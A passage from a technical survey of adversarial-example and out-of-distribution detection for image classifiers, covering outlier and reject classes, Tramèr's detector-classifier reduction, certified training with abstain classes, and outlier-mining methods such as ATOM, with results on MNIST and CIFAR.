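Grosse and colleagues also trained the MNIST outlier class on one attack and tested it on the other. After training on saliency-map examples, the network made errors on 20.8% of gradient examples at an ε of 0.1, 2.95% at 0.275 and 0.29% at 0.6. After training on gradient examples, it did much worse on saliency-map examples, making errors on 90.37% and detecting the other 9.63%.

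The asymmetry is probably due to one attack making more conspicuous changes than the other. A digit's background is almost entirely black, and the gradient method turns much of it grey. An outlier class trained on these images can detect them from the background alone, but that doesn't help it detect a digit with 20 altered pixels. Training on saliency-map examples forces the outlier class to respond to a few misplaced pixels, and a grey background contains hundreds. The mistakes on clean digits fit this explanation, since the network trained on saliency-map examples put some of them in the outlier class and the network trained on gradient examples did not. Grosse and colleagues took this as a sign that saliency-map examples lie between the digit classes and gradient examples lie away from them.

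Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, found a similar asymmetry with a separate detector network that takes the classifier's internal features as input. One of their attacks, DeepFool, makes small changes by looking for the nearest class boundary. On ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on DeepFool was 84% accurate on fast-gradient-sign examples. A detector trained on fast-gradient-sign examples was 61% accurate on DeepFool, where guessing would give 50%. But on CIFAR-10 the detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly, so training on the subtler attack does not reliably produce a detector that works on other attacks.

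The size of the change matters in much the same way. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate detector on CIFAR-10 images altered with an ε of 0.03. The detector caught practically all examples with an ε of 0.03 or more, but only 0.3% of those with an ε of 0.01. This is what one would expect if the detector had in effect learned a cutoff of 0.015, halfway between no change and 0.03.

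Unlike Grosse's group, Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on either the gradient or the saliency-map attack did not transfer to the other. The saliency-map examples in the Grosse experiment changed up to 200 pixels, a quarter of the image, which may have helped the detector recognize other attacks, but nobody has tested this explanation directly. When Gong and colleagues trained on both attacks, their detector exceeded 99% accuracy on each. This remedy covers only the attacks a defender thinks to include, an objection that *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, also makes to the outlier class.

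Detectors may be getting better at finding adversarial examples from attacks they weren't trained on. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares detectors trained on two gradient attacks and tested on others. Two older detectors found 51% and 45% of the examples from one unfamiliar attack, and the new detector found all of them.

### Grading the label by the size of the change

Training on smaller changes would help with subtle attacks, but it would also put training outliers very close to clean inputs. Ordinary test images also differ slightly from the training data, so a network that rejects every small difference will reject some of them. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces the all-or-nothing outlier label with a graded one. The target probability of its extra output, NULL, grows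 with the size of the change.

To set the grades, they briefly train the network on clean data, then alter validation images one pixel at a time until the network misclassifies them. The NULL target for a given amount of change is the share of images misclassified after less change. If 30% of images are misclassified before 2% of their pixels have changed, an adversarial example with 2% of its pixels changed gets a NULL target of 0.3. Most of the remaining probability goes to the original label, so for MNIST the full target in this example would be 0.3 for NULL, 0.63 for the correct digit and 0.07 shared among the other nine digits.

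Training then alternates at random between clean images and adversarial examples. The method generates new adversarial examples against the current network each time, pushing them towards the real labels and away from NULL. Generating them this way may matter as much as the grading. The training outliers in the Grosse experiment came from a network with no outlier class, so none of them were designed to avoid one.

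Clean accuracy barely changed, going from 99.35% to 99.46% on MNIST and from 97.77% to 97.37% on a set of German traffic signs. Hosseini and colleagues then attacked the network with adversarial examples made on substitute models. None succeeded on MNIST. On traffic signs, attacks that changed only some of the pixels almost never succeeded, and the fast gradient sign method succeeded less than 10% of the time. The mistakes came from changes of moderate size, since small changes usually left the label unchanged and large ones led to NULL. The attack used in training had changed only some of the pixels, so protection again carried over from sparse changes to changes across the whole image.

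The zero on MNIST is not directly comparable with Grosse's 2.7% and 6.7%, because Hosseini's attacker had only 150 labelled digits for building a substitute, while Grosse's had the target's full training set. Hosseini and colleagues also designed NULL for attackers who can't see inside the network and did not test it with direct attacks. They give no results for an ungraded NULL label, so it is unknown how much the grading helps. They tried uniform-output training and found a worse trade-off between accuracy and detection, but published no figures.

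Grading also works without an extra output. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, shift the target from the correct label towards equal probabilities as the change δ grows, and reject inputs with low confidence. The correct label's weight is

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. With ρ set to 10, a change half the maximum size leaves a weight of about 0.001, so the target is already almost uniform. Training used only attacks that can change every pixel slightly, yet robustness also improved against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. This is the direction in which Grosse's outlier class failed. The network apparently learned to lose confidence with distance from the data, which depends less on what a particular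 attack looks like.

Other researchers kept the extra output but changed which answers count as correct. Grosse's labels penalize a network in training for reading an altered 3 as a 3, although this is the best possible outcome. In *Playing it Safe* (2019), Laidlaw and Feizi accept either the true label or an "abstain" class for an adversarial example. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) describes a related loss, the smaller of the classification and detection losses, which the network can lower by either recovering the label or rejecting the input.

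## Attackers who know about the outlier class

Grosse and colleagues had full access to the retrained network when they attacked it, but they used the fast gradient sign method, which makes poor use of that access. How well a test measures a defence depends on what the attacker knows and whether the attack uses that knowledge.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. An unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists and makes adversarial examples for the undefended network. A partly informed attacker knows that the network has an outlier class and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained network nor the exact training data, so must develop the attack on a substitute network. A fully informed attacker has the trained network with all its parameters. Partly and fully informed attackers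 are both adaptive, since they design their inputs with the defence in mind.

A defence that withstands every fully informed attacker also withstands less informed attackers, who have fewer options. But one failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is this strong, because the attack may have been badly designed, as the direct attack on the MicroRNA network probably was.

Carlini and Wagner tested the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues on MNIST. It caught 98.5% of adversarial examples when the attacker didn't know about it, but a fully informed attacker succeeded every time with only about 10% more distortion.

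### Why training on fixed examples gives no guarantee

The training loss for an outlier class is an average over a fixed list of outliers, but a robust network has to handle every alteration an attacker could make. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even an attacker who can only leave each pixel alone or move it towards grey by a fixed amount has $2^{784}$ versions to choose from, or about $10^{236}$. The training set contains a few of them. The network generalises to many of the rest, but if it missed only one in a billion, about $10^{227}$ would still get through, and an adaptive attacker needs just one. The list also goes out of date because each retraining changes which inputs fool the network, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they retrained theirs repeatedly.

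A robust outlier class would have to do well on the worst alteration of each input. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the quantity to minimise. For a network f whose outlier class has the label K+1, it is

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(x') \notin \{y,\, K+1\}\}\right]$$

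Here x is an unaltered input with true label y, x′ is any version of it within distance ε, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The network fails on x if it mislabels or rejects the original, or if it gives any altered version a wrong label. Because rejecting the original counts as a failure, a network that rejects everything fails on every input.

Suppose a network misreads or rejects 20 of 1,000 unaltered digits, and 100 of the others each have at least one alteration within ε that produces a wrong label. The risk is then 12%, however many such alterations each of those 100 has. Attacks can only give a lower bound on the risk, because they can miss alterations that would work.

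Under the definition, rejecting a slightly altered input doesn't add to the risk, so a network can have a low risk even if an attacker can block legitimate inputs by changing them slightly.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that the option to reject altered images at most doubles the distance at which a classifier can be robust, if computing time doesn't matter. This advantage is smaller than one might expect, because rejecting an altered image looks much easier than working out what it originally showed. Given a detector f that is robust at distance ε, the proof builds a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at ε/2. It handles an input x̂ as follows.

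1. Run f on x̂. If f gives a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f does not reject, and return the label f gives it.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an original x on which f is robust at ε, and let the attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If f labels x̂, the label must be correct, since x̂ is well within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search in step 2 cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and f labels x correctly. The search may find some other input x′ first. By the triangle inequality,

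$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so f must either reject x′ or label it correctly. Since f did not reject it, the label is correct. The new classifier therefore fails at ε/2 only on originals where the detector already failed at ε. It is also at least as accurate on unaltered inputs, since it copies every label that f gives.

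Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. For example, two classes might have one genuine input each, 10 units apart on a line. A detector that accepts only those two points catches every change smaller than 10, because no such change can turn one into the other. A classifier that picks the nearer point is right for every change smaller than 5.

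The reverse construction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input x̂ whenever some input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. To evade it, an attacker needs an x̂ for which every input within ε/2 gets the same wrong label. But if x̂ is within ε of a clean input x, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly and the attack fails. The detector lowers clean accuracy because it also rejects genuine inputs close to a class boundary.

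Neither construction is practical. Step 2 requires searching every image in a region of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for a neural network. The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey it.

### What this implies about claims of large gains

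The reduction lets researchers check a detector's results against the better-tested results for classifiers. If a detector is 90% robust at ε, a classifier that is 90% robust at ε/2 exists and needs no more training data. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any known at the time, although none of the papers included such a claim.

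Most of these papers did not report the worst-case risk, so Tramèr estimated it by adding the clean error, the share of genuine inputs rejected and the share of adversarial examples accepted. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best known classifier reached a robust accuracy of 10% against changes half as large. On MNIST, the tests of the same detector allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, which is enough to replace one digit with another.

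The estimate for Grosse and colleagues' defence was at least 98% at an ε of 0.5, compared with 94% for the best classifier at 0.25. Halving the distance for the classifier makes sense here because a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could read but any detector could learn to reject. The implied gain is only four percentage points, so this check alone would hardly have exposed the defence. The check can identify an implausibly good claim, but a defence that passes it may still not work.

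The check deserves less weight if unlimited computing at test time could make classifiers more robust, because a detector might then imply a highly robust classifier that nobody can run, which would be no reason for suspicion. Tramèr leaves the question open but doubts that more computing would help, because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to give altered images their original labels, can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. A simpler explanation for the twelve results is that most of the papers tested fixed attacks and treated them as the worst case.

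Theorems about classifiers also extend to detectors. If every classifier for some task must give up clean accuracy to be robust at a given distance, every detector must give up clean accuracy to be robust at twice that distance. A detector that achieved this factor of two with a reasonable amount of computation would still be useful, but the gain is much smaller than the near-perfect detection rates in early papers suggested.

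### Certified training with an outlier class

One way to escape the cycle of attacks and repairs is to prove that no alteration within ε succeeds. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, did this for a network with an outlier class, which they call an abstain class. For an original with label y, the proof has to show that for every wrong class k

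$$\min_{x'} \ \max\left(z_y(x') - z_k(x'),\ z_{K+1}(x') - z_k(x')\right) \ge 0$$

where x′ ranges over all versions of the image with no pixel changed by more than ε. In words, the true class or the outlier class must always score at least as high as k.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large networks, so the method uses interval bound propagation, which computes a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. If a layer has weights W and biases b, and its inputs lie within r of a centre c, its outputs before the activation function lie within |W|r of Wc + b. Repeating this layer by layer takes little more computation than running the network twice.

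The ranges always contain the true values, but they are often too wide because the method ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. This excess width grows with every layer, so the method can fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

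The outlier class adds a complication because the network may rely on the true class for some alterations and on the outlier class for others. The certificate therefore uses a weighted average of the two classes' leads over k. This average never exceeds the larger lead, so if it is positive, at least one of the two classes beats k. Suppose the true class leads k by 2 under one alteration and trails it by 1 under another, while the outlier class does the opposite. Neither class beats k under both alterations, but with equal weights their average lead is 0.5 each time, which proves that one of them beats k in each case. The method looks for a single weight that keeps the average positive over the whole range of alterations.

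Training minimises the sum of three losses: the ordinary loss on clean images, the worst-case classification loss on altered images, and the worst-case value of the smaller of the true-label and outlier-class losses. Upper bounds from the intervals replace the two worst-case terms, so the network learns to be both robust and easy to certify.

### Several outlier classes

A single outlier class may have too simple a shape to cover all the alterations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* illustrates this with genuine data clustered around 0 on a line and adversarial data around −10 and 10. A network with no hidden layer and one outlier class can put only one cutoff on the line, so it misses one adversarial cluster, and its best possible error is about 34%. With two outlier classes, it can put cutoffs at −5 and 5, and the error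 falls below 1%. Logistic regression had the same difficulty with the blood samples.

An extra layer could merge several outlier classes into one. The resulting network would be equivalent, but its interval bounds would be wider. In a test on 400 points, interval bounds failed to certify 13 for a two-layer network with two outlier classes and 21 for the equivalent three-layer network with one.

Adding more outlier classes does not always improve results. In the example on the line, training can get stuck with both outlier classes covering the same side. A small CIFAR-10 network had the same problem. Its results improved up to four outlier classes and then declined, until ten did worse than one. Penalizing any outlier class that contributes less than a set share to the certificates kept performance nearly constant from four classes upwards, so a designer can use as many outlier classes as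 real ones without searching for the best number.

The table gives results for deeper networks on CIFAR-10. Certified error is the share of test images for which the method could not prove that every alteration gets the true label or an outlier label. An ε of 8/255 means eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

| Network and method of proof | Clean error, ε = 8/255 | Certified error, ε = 8/255 | Clean error, ε = 16/255 | Certified error, ε = 16/255 |
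|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier class, intervals | 50.51% | 68.44% | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| One outlier class, intervals | 55.60% | 63.63% | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| Several outlier classes, intervals | 56.72% | 61.45% | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| Several outlier classes, β-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% | 66.25% | 62.81% |

β-CROWN is a slower method of proof. When the intervals leave open whether a neuron is active, it splits the problem into two cases and bounds each separately. It is too slow to use during training. The last two rows describe the same networks, so the gain from using several outlier classes instead of one is the two or three points between the second and third rows.

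These guarantees come with a large loss of accuracy. The networks misclassify more than half of all clean images, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets well over 90% right. At 16/255, the networks with several outlier classes have a lower certified error than clean error. This is possible because the certificate accepts the outlier label even for an unaltered image, while clean error counts that label as a mistake. At least 3.4% of the clean test images must therefore have gone to an outlier class. Under Tramèr's definition those images are failures, so the risk could not be below 66.25%.

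The results fit the reduction quite well. Tramèr compared a detector, the network with one outlier class, to the best certified classifier without one. The classifier was provably correct on 39% of images at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, and the detector reached 37% and 32% at twice those distances. Using several outlier classes with the tighter proof raises the detector's figures to about 42% and 37%, which makes the match less close, though part of that gain comes from β-CROWN.

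A certificate covers only a specified set of alterations, in this case changes to each pixel up to a fixed limit. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 because certified training takes too much computation on much larger datasets. They also started from images of the known classes, whereas Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use interval bounds to certify low confidence around inputs that belong to none of the classes.

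### Recent attempts without certificates

Some later defences keep extra outputs but use them to recover the label instead of rejecting the input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, gave each real class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. If the dummy for "cat" scores highest, the system answers "cat". The dummy classes are meant to loosen adversarial training's requirement that the network put a clean image and its altered version in the same class. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that up to 40% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples defeated every version of adversarial training they compared.

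The first and simplest version of the method labelled clean images with the real classes and altered ones with the dummy classes. Its accuracy was very high against the attack used in training but collapsed against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks not used in training. An outlier class with all-or-nothing labels is prone to the same overfitting. The final version splits each target between a real class and its dummy. On CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

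Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, re-evaluated this defence with an attacker that takes the dummy classes into account. The defence's accuracy fell from 58.61% to 29.52%, well below the 46.74% that the same training had reached without dummy classes. The defence had benefited from being tested with AutoAttack, which is demanding for ordinary classifiers but was not designed for networks with extra outputs.

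*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains against an adaptive attacker. The method leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, on images altered to fool the current version of the verifier. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of clean images.

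When attackers had full knowledge of the system and an ε of 8/255, it accepted 51% to 57% of the examples that fooled the classifier, depending on the dataset. Four simpler detectors, including the maximum-softmax baseline, accepted at least 97% when the attack targeted them. Nearly all of this advantage came from training against the adaptive attacker. Without that training, the share accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

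These numbers are believable by Tramèr's standard. On CIFAR-10, subtracting the clean error of 7%, the false rejections of 5.6% and the 57.2% of attacks accepted from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of about 30%. That is far less than the 79% that the best classifier had reached at 4/255, and less than the 46.74% that plain adversarial training achieved at 8/255 with no option to reject. The verifier does, however, keep the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, about 93% on clean images before rejections.

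The protection did not extend to every kind of alteration. When the attack limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the system accepted about 95% of successful examples on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On STL-10, whose photographs are larger, it accepted 38%. Image size may explain the difference. The attack allowed a total change of up to 3.0, measured as Euclidean distance. The per-pixel limit used in training allows at most 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the attack could make much larger changes than any used to train the verifier. For an STL-10 image at its usual 96 by 96 pixels, the training limit allows up to 5.2, which is more than the attack could use.

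## Unrelated photographs as training outliers

Fooling images and adversarial examples are inconvenient training outliers because they have to be made by attacking a network, and retraining that network changes which ones work. Photographs from an unrelated dataset are readily available and don't depend on any network. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, trained an outlier class on such photographs and reported that the class also detected many adversarial examples, although its training data contained none.

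Abbasi and Gagné explain this by over-generalisation, their term for confident labelling in regions where a network had no training data. Their MNIST network, for example, averaged about 86% confidence on printed letters. If adversarial examples lie in the same empty regions, an outlier class that covers those regions should catch both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. In *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018), Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues developed the method under the name "dustbin class" and tested it on more datasets and attacks.

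### Outliers that surround the known classes

Abbasi and colleagues illustrate the effect of outlier choice with "two moons", a toy problem in which two classes form interlocking crescents on a plane. Outliers placed along the boundary between the crescents train the network to reject a strip there, but it still assigns most of the empty plane to one class or the other. A compact clump of outliers beside one crescent is little better. Only outliers spread evenly around both crescents train the network to reject most of the empty plane.

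Nobody can check by eye whether a set of photographs lies around all the known classes, so Abbasi and colleagues propose giving the candidate outliers to an ordinary network and counting how many it confidently assigns to each class. Roughly equal counts suggest that the candidates lie around all the classes, while lopsided counts suggest that they are clumped together.

A CIFAR-10 network assigned most house numbers from SVHN to five of its ten classes. It spread photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, more evenly after the researchers removed categories that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as vehicles. An outlier class trained on SVHN rejected 99.9% of new house numbers, but under 4% of CIFAR-100 photographs and none of the scenes in LSUN, a set of photographs of rooms and buildings. An outlier class trained on CIFAR-100 rejected 95% of CIFAR-100 photographs, 93%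 of house numbers and 86% of the LSUN scenes.

The evidence for the histogram test is thin. Abbasi and colleagues compared only two pairs of datasets, and the worse set in each pair (house numbers in one, scenes in the other) was also the less varied. A set can also pass the test and still leave the network unable to reject many outliers. A scaled-down ImageNet was the preferred set for a CIFAR-100 network, but the outlier class trained on it rejected only 24% of house numbers. *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets* (2019) replaced the histogram with numerical measures of how well a set covers the surroundings of the known classes. Networks trained on the top-ranked set consistently rejected more outliers than those trained on other sets.

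Abbasi and colleagues added a second kind of outlier to cover the boundaries between classes, where many attacks end up. They took a correctly classified training image $x_i$, found the most similar image $x_j$ from a different class, judging similarity by the network's last convolutional layer, and averaged the two pixel by pixel:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}x_j$$

The CIFAR networks trained on 15,000 photographs from another dataset and 15,000 of these averages, alongside 50,000 ordinary images.

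Trained with both kinds of outlier, the MNIST network rejected every test image from two datasets it hadn't been trained on, one of handwritten characters and one of greyscale photographs. The CIFAR-10 network rejected 92% of house numbers, 87% of small ImageNet photographs and 85% of scenes. OpenMax, a detector that recalibrates the logits with a statistical model of each class, rejected between 45% and 68% of the images in these sets. The comparison is fair because the two methods rejected similar shares of known images, 10% for OpenMax and 8.7% for the outlier class. On CIFAR-100, the outlier class rejected nearly all the scenes but only 16% of house numbers, while OpenMax rejected 62% of house numbers. So good results on several unseen datasets don't guarantee a good result on another.

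### Adversarial examples made on another network

Abbasi and colleagues then generated adversarial examples by attacking an ordinary network and passed them to a network with an outlier class, which had started from different random weights. This is the unaware attacker, the weakest kind. The table gives results for the network trained on both kinds of outlier. For the ordinary network, every example it did not label correctly counts as an error.

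| Test images | Ordinary network: correct | With outlier class: correct | Rejected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 35.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 1.9% | 5.4% | 89.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 90.5% | 86.7% | 8.7% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 36.2% | 29.5% | 45.1% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 56.8% | 42.8% | 40.3% | 16.9% |
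| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 75.5% | 73.4% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-100, fast gradient sign | 67.7% | 50.0% | 36.9% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 77.2% | 66.3% | 15.3% | 18.4% |

Errors fell in every row, but on the CIFAR sets the outlier class also rejected some images that the ordinary network labels correctly. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, it halved the errors by rejecting 8.7% of the images. Rejecting the 8.7% of images on which an ordinary network is least confident would also avoid many errors, but Abbasi and colleagues don't make that comparison.

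These results may or may not support a common cause, depending on which outliers produced them. Abbasi and colleagues also trained networks on each kind of outlier separately, and on adversarial examples from an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method.

| Training outliers | MNIST: letters rejected | MNIST: DeepFool rejected | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 photographs rejected | CIFAR-10: DeepFool rejected |
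|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another dataset | 99.96% | 4.7% | 95.4% | 33.2% |
| Averaged pairs | 48.0% | 78.1% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 80.8% | 35.7% | 0.8% | 14.1% |
| Another dataset and averaged pairs | 99.98% | 89.8% | 96.2% | 40.3% |

The MNIST results are evidence against a common cause. A network trained on letters rejected nearly all new letters but hardly any DeepFool examples. Training on averaged digits worked far better against DeepFool, but perhaps only because averaging turns black-and-white strokes grey and attacks also leave grey pixels. On CIFAR-10, where averaging leaves no such obvious trace, training on averaged pairs alone caught only 5% of DeepFool examples.

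The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence for the link. With only CIFAR-100 photographs as training outliers, the network rejected a third of DeepFool examples but only 6% of unaltered images. But this outlier class seems to have rejected ambiguous images in general, and DeepFool's examples are ambiguous because it stops as soon as an image crosses a class boundary. Errors on unaltered photographs fell from 9.5% to 5.7%.

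Training on adversarial examples had the opposite result on CIFAR-10. The network rejected every fast-gradient-sign example but under 1% of CIFAR-100 photographs, so fixing one weakness can leave the other in place. Over-generalisation is probably only a partial cause of both weaknesses. Covering the empty regions would not remove errors like those in Gilmer and colleagues' two-spheres experiment, because those errors lay within the data distribution.

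The tests with fully informed attackers are weaker still. Abbasi and Gagné ran two-step gradient attacks directly on their networks. The outlier class cut the attacks' success rate from 92% to 37% on MNIST and from 89% to 49% on CIFAR-10, but Abbasi and Gagné acknowledge that more steps can raise the rate. Abbasi and colleagues measured only how often the direction of an attack led to the outlier class instead of a wrong label. An adaptive attacker would avoid that class, as Carlini and Wagner did against the version trained on adversarial examples.

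### Several reject outputs

Unrelated photographs show streets, faces, food and much else, and a single outlier label groups them all together. *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) instead gave networks five reject outputs for ten-class problems and ten for CIFAR-100. The outliers had no labels, so the network assigned them to reject outputs during training.

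1. Train the classifier on the known classes until it performs well.
2. Mix unlabelled outliers into each batch, five for every known image.
3. If a reject output has the highest score for an outlier, use that output as the outlier's label. Otherwise, pick a reject output at random.
4. Update the network on both the known labels and these pseudo-labels, and repeat.

The detection score is the sum of the reject probabilities. This makes R reject outputs equivalent to one outlier class with the logit

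$$z_{\text{out}} = \ln\left(e^{z_{K+1}} + \dots + e^{z_{K+R}}\right)$$

which is high wherever any of the reject logits is high. This gives the same flexibility as the several outlier classes in certified training, but nothing in the procedure makes the groups meaningful. The first labels are random, and later training reinforces whatever pattern emerges from them.

For every dataset except MNIST, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection from which Mohseni and colleagues removed the CIFAR images. They compared their method, which uses reject outputs, with Outlier Exposure, the best-known form of uniform-output training, on five unseen datasets. Their method's average AUROC was 0.977 on CIFAR-10 and 0.882 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.959 and 0.814 for Outlier Exposure and 0.887 and 0.730 for the maximum-softmax baseline. The two training methods performed almost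 the same when the test outliers most resembled the known classes. A CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.777 with reject outputs and 0.775 with Outlier Exposure.

Extra reject outputs don't seem to explain the gain. When Mohseni and colleagues varied the number of reject outputs from 1 to 50 on CIFAR-10, AUROC averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of only 0.003. On CIFAR-100 the standard deviation was 0.054. They call this effect "mild", but it is too large for that description, and they don't report which numbers of outputs worked well.

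The source of the outliers mattered more. Replacing Tiny Images with a large ImageNet collection lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.974 to 0.904, and blending some of the known images into the ImageNet outliers raised it only to 0.917. The CIFAR classes came from Tiny Images, so outliers from that collection resemble the known images in style and resolution. A defender with a different task may have no such collection, although photographs left over from collecting the training data might work instead.

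### Outliers altered to be accepted

An attacker can start from an image that belongs to none of the classes a network knows. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, took images from unrelated datasets and altered them slightly until a network gave them a chosen label. In one test, they altered 30 harmless images, including handwritten digits and plain noise, until a commercial content-moderation service classed them as explicit, gory, suggestive or drug-related. The attacks took an average of about 3,000 queries each. Someone could use such images to overwhelm human moderators with false alarms.

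Detectors designed for unaltered outliers failed badly on adversarially altered ones. ODIN, a refinement of the maximum-softmax baseline, detected over 78% of unaltered images from each outlier dataset. But ODIN missed 97% of altered ImageNet photographs when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps.

Adversarial training on the known classes gave only partial protection. With a limit of 8 steps, attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached a randomly chosen label for 23% of CIFAR-10 photographs, 45% of ImageNet photographs and 88% of noise images. Much of the resistance the network learned on its training images did not extend to attacks that started from other kinds of images.

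Sehwag and colleagues responded by including outliers in the adversarial training, with a separate background class for each outlier dataset. Each class had 5,000 images, the same as a CIFAR-10 class. A class trained on ImageNet cut the attack's success rate from 44.9% to 7.4% on other ImageNet photographs and from 88.6% to zero on noise. It helped less on VOC12, a set of photographs of everyday objects, where the rate fell from 54.9% to 36.3%. A class trained on handwritten digits reduced the rate on ImageNet only slightly, to 42.9%.

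With all four background classes at once, the attack's success rate was 8.6% on ImageNet and 1.3% on photographs from the internet, but 31.6% on VOC12, even though VOC12 was one of the four. VOC12 includes cats, dogs, birds and horses, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so some of its "outliers" probably belonged to known classes. Accuracy on known images fell by 3.1 percentage points. When Sehwag and colleagues doubled the attack's limit to 16 steps, its success rate rose to 49% on ImageNet and 80% on VOC12.

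Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) later re-tested this defence in *ATOM*, using a single background class trained on 5,000 Tiny Images. On CIFAR-10, the defence accepted 25% of unaltered outliers from six other datasets and 99.98% of altered ones. Their attack had an easier goal because any known label counted as a success, while Sehwag and colleagues required one particular label. This goal is also more realistic if the attacker only wants to get an image past the detector.

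### How ATOM selects its outliers

Chen and colleagues argue that random outliers waste most of the training. After some epochs, the network gives most of Tiny Images an outlier probability close to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the outlier logit is $p_{K+1} - 1$, so an outlier that already scores 0.99 pulls on that logit with a fiftieth of the force of one that scores 0.5. ATOM, short for Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining, therefore chooses a new set of outliers before each epoch:

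1. Draw N images at random from the outlier pool.
2. Compute the outlier probability of each with the current network, and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Skip the first qN images and keep the next n.
4. Train for one epoch on the known images and the outliers kept, altering half of those outliers to lower their outlier probability.

The loss for altered outliers uses the worst change δ that a short gradient attack can find within 8 brightness steps per pixel:

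$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_{K+1}(u+\delta)\right]$$

where u is a selected outlier and λ is 1.

Setting q to zero would select the outliers that are hardest for the network, but in Tiny Images these are often hard because they show a known class. On CIFAR-10, with N at 400,000, n at 100,000 and q at 0.125, ATOM skips the 50,000 hardest images, keeps the next 100,000 and ignores the remaining 250,000. On CIFAR-100, q is 0.5, so every outlier kept is easier than the median, and calling them "hardest" is misleading. The rule does as much to avoid mislabelled outliers as to find difficult ones.

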